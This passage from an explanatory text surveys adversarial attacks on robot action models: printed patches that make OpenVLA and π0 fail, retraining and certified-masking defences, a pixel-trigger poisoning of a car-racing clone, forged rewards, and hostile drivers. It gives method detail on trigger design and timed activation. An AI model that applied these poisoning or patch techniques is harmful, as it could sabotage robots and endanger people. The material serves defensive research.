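OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two models have a second camera on the robot's wrist, which may give them some protection. The optimised patches tended to look like robot arms, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the image encoders rely too much on the appearance of the arm, which is in nearly every training image. If they are right, narrow coverage in the recordings contributes to this weakness too, but here the recordings lack visual variety rather than unusual moves by an opponent.

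An attacker may not know which model a robot uses. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch computed on OpenVLA and tested on other models. In simulation, the patch cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT, a close relative, from 98 to 6 per cent. For versions trained on separate groups of tasks, the average success rate fell from 97 to 44 per cent. For π0, which has a different design and different training data, it fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. Developers who build on a public model therefore take a greater risk, since attackers can practise on the same model. In a small test with a real robot, every attempt at three tasks failed under attack.

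Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, needed only the models' outputs. They optimised the surface pattern of a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, which they printed and placed near a real two-armed robot. Average success over five tasks fell from 60 to 28 per cent for π0 and from 43 to 18 per cent for RDT, another model that generates actions by diffusion. They report no real-robot trials with a plain ball, so some of the fall may be due to having any unfamiliar object nearby.

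Instructions need protection as well as camera images. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) introduces a test suite that attacks the image, the wording of the instruction, and the link between the instruction and the image.

### Retraining against patches

The obvious defence is to train on attacked images. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same output with a patch as without one. The model's average task success under their attack rose from 0 to 34 per cent, though it was only 9 per cent on the group with the longest tasks. Success without a patch fell only from 75 to 73 per cent.

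A defence may also look better than it is if the attacker keeps using the old patch. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained OpenVLA-OFT in the same way, then computed new patches against the retrained model. The table shows success rates on the LIBERO Goal and Long groups with patches in both camera views.

| Tasks | No defence | Retrained, old patches | Retrained, new patches |
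|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22% | 96% | 85% |
| Long | 10% | 85% | 44% |

On the Long tasks, new patches removed more than half of the improvement. Changing the type of attack did even more damage. On the Goal tasks, a retrained OpenVLA succeeded 60 per cent of the time against the kind of patch it had trained on, but only 3 per cent of the time against an attack that disrupts the model's attention. Another retraining method, SARF, reached 75 per cent against the patch and 73 per cent against the attention attack. Defended Go programs were also vulnerable to attacks missing from their training, so a fair test should include attacks that the defence was not built for.

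Retraining every policy separately takes a lot of resources. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded how retraining changed the encoder's weights on some tasks and added a rescaled average of those changes to a policy for another task. They tested this on a real robot with printed patches, running 100 trials for each task and condition. Averaged over four tasks, the success rate was 68 per cent without a patch and 20 per cent with one. Adding the averaged changes raised success with a patch to 46 per cent, and retraining on the task itself raised it to 49 per cent.

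### A guarantee against small patches

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, take a different approach, which can guarantee some of a robot's actions whatever the patch looks like. The program has a grid of overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides any patch up to a certain size. Each time the robot needs new actions, the program does the following:

1. It hides one region of the image and runs the model to get a candidate action.
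2. It keeps that region hidden, hides a second region as well and runs the model again. It repeats this for every possible second region.
3. If all the results are close to the candidate, the robot carries out the candidate. Otherwise the program starts again with a different first region.

One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch. The image under that mask is the same as it would have been without an attack, so the patch did not affect the resulting action. Because the candidate is close to this action, the patch cannot have changed the candidate by more than the permitted difference. If no candidate passes, the robot uses the most consistent one, but without a guarantee.

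In simulation with patches, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94 per cent of episodes, and every action in those episodes had the guarantee. π0 succeeded in 84 per cent of episodes, but in only 62 per cent did it succeed with the guarantee on every action. A real robot running a newer model, π0.5, succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes had the guarantee throughout. Ten trials per condition are too few to show that the defence helped on the real robot.

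The guarantee has several limits:

- **Size.** Square masks $M$ pixels wide and spaced $s$ pixels apart cover patches up to $M-s+1$ pixels wide. With $M=75$ and $s=38$ the limit is 38 pixels. The patches of Xu and colleagues were 50 pixels wide, so masks of that width would have to be at most 26 pixels apart. A universal perturbation changes the whole image, and no mask can hide it.
- **Meaning.** The guarantee covers the robot's actions, not the success of the task. Success also requires the model to work well with parts of the image hidden.
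- **Tolerance.** The permitted difference comes from episodes without attacks. Lu and colleagues set it so that at least half of such episodes should pass. A stricter tolerance would make the guarantee stronger but reject more of them.
- **Computation.** With 64 masks, a guaranteed decision takes at least 65 runs of the model, and thousands if many candidates fail.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Developers often train on public recordings, and an attacker may be able to alter some of them. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, did this with a car-racing video game. They put a red square of three by three pixels in the corner of 5 per cent of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, which was 2.31 per cent of the dataset. They left the recorded actions unchanged, so every altered frame still showed sensible driving.

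A clone trained on these recordings learned to associate the square with accelerating. Without the square, it averaged 839, compared with 841 for a clone trained on clean data, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem. When the team added the square to test images, the poisoned clone chose to accelerate 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the clean one.

The harm depended on when the square appeared. The team could show it up to 100 times in a race. Showing it at random moments reduced the average score only from 833 to 795, since accelerating is often harmless. The average fell to −4,732 when they showed it only at moments when the clone was very confident about some other action, such as turning in a sharp bend. The standard error over 100 races was 1,179, so a minority of disastrous races probably accounts for much of that figure. A less conspicuous patch of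 grey noise, shown at similarly chosen moments, reduced the score from 858 to 577.

An attacker who poisons the training data can choose in advance what the clone will do and what will trigger it, whereas an opponent who exploits missing data has to find a situation where the clone happens to guess badly. Kalra and colleagues studied only one game with a small network, and they inserted the square directly into the images. They tested no defence, so their results do not show how easily a developer could find or remove such a trigger.

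### Forged returns

An attacker who poisons the training data of a return-conditioned policy can also alter the recorded rewards. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded episodes reached the return that the user requests. An attacker adds 100 episodes that start with a harmful action, which no genuine episode contains, and forges their rewards to show the same return. The forged episodes make up about 1 per cent of the data, so a plain clone would start with the harmful action about 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the return-conditioned policy would do so half the time, because half of the episodes with the requested return are forged.

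Minimax relabelling is instead sensitive to forged defeats. At $\alpha = 0.01$, one return of 0 among 99 returns of 6 halves an action's label, so an attacker who forges a few defeats can make the policy avoid a good action. Both calculations assume that the network fits the altered data exactly, and a real network might react more or less strongly.

### Other road users

A hostile driver can attack a driving policy without access to the car's cameras or training data. A developer can look for such attacks by freezing the policy in a simulator and optimising the movements of nearby cars, cyclists or pedestrians until the policy crashes. The calculation is the same as training an exploiter against a frozen game agent, but the developer has to restrict what the other road users can do. A simulated car that swerves into the policy's car from the side would hit any driver, so the developer would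 learn nothing about the policy from the crash. A useful scene could happen on a real road, and a competent driver would survive it.

Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 25 metres apart, and the cloned policy controls the car behind. Nobody in its training data braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the clone never does either. If the car in front brakes at that rate, it stops after 50 metres. The clone reacts after one second and stops after 70 metres, 5 metres behind it.

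Now suppose the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after 25 metres. A competent driver with the same reaction time could brake just as hard, stop after 45 metres and still have 5 metres to spare. The clone would need 70 metres but has only 50, so it crashes. The clone may still have copied its demonstrators perfectly, because they never had to brake like this.

Asking for a high return can make a policy even easier to attack. Villaflor and colleagues tested a Decision Transformer that crashed whenever the car in front braked, so a hostile driver could make it crash every time by braking.

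Developers can retrain the policy on the scenes they find, as long as they also record how a competent driver would respond. In the example, recordings of hard braking would supply the missing response. Those recordings might not help when a car cuts in from the next lane, so developers should test the retrained policy on kinds of scenes it has not trained on and search for new crashes.

Such tests also measure something different from exploitability in a zero-sum game. Most other drivers want to avoid a crash too, so a policy that a hostile driver could easily defeat may rarely crash in normal traffic. The search is still useful for accident prevention, because a careless driver can also brake suddenly. To estimate how often such braking would cause a crash, the developer would also need to know how common each scene is on real roads.
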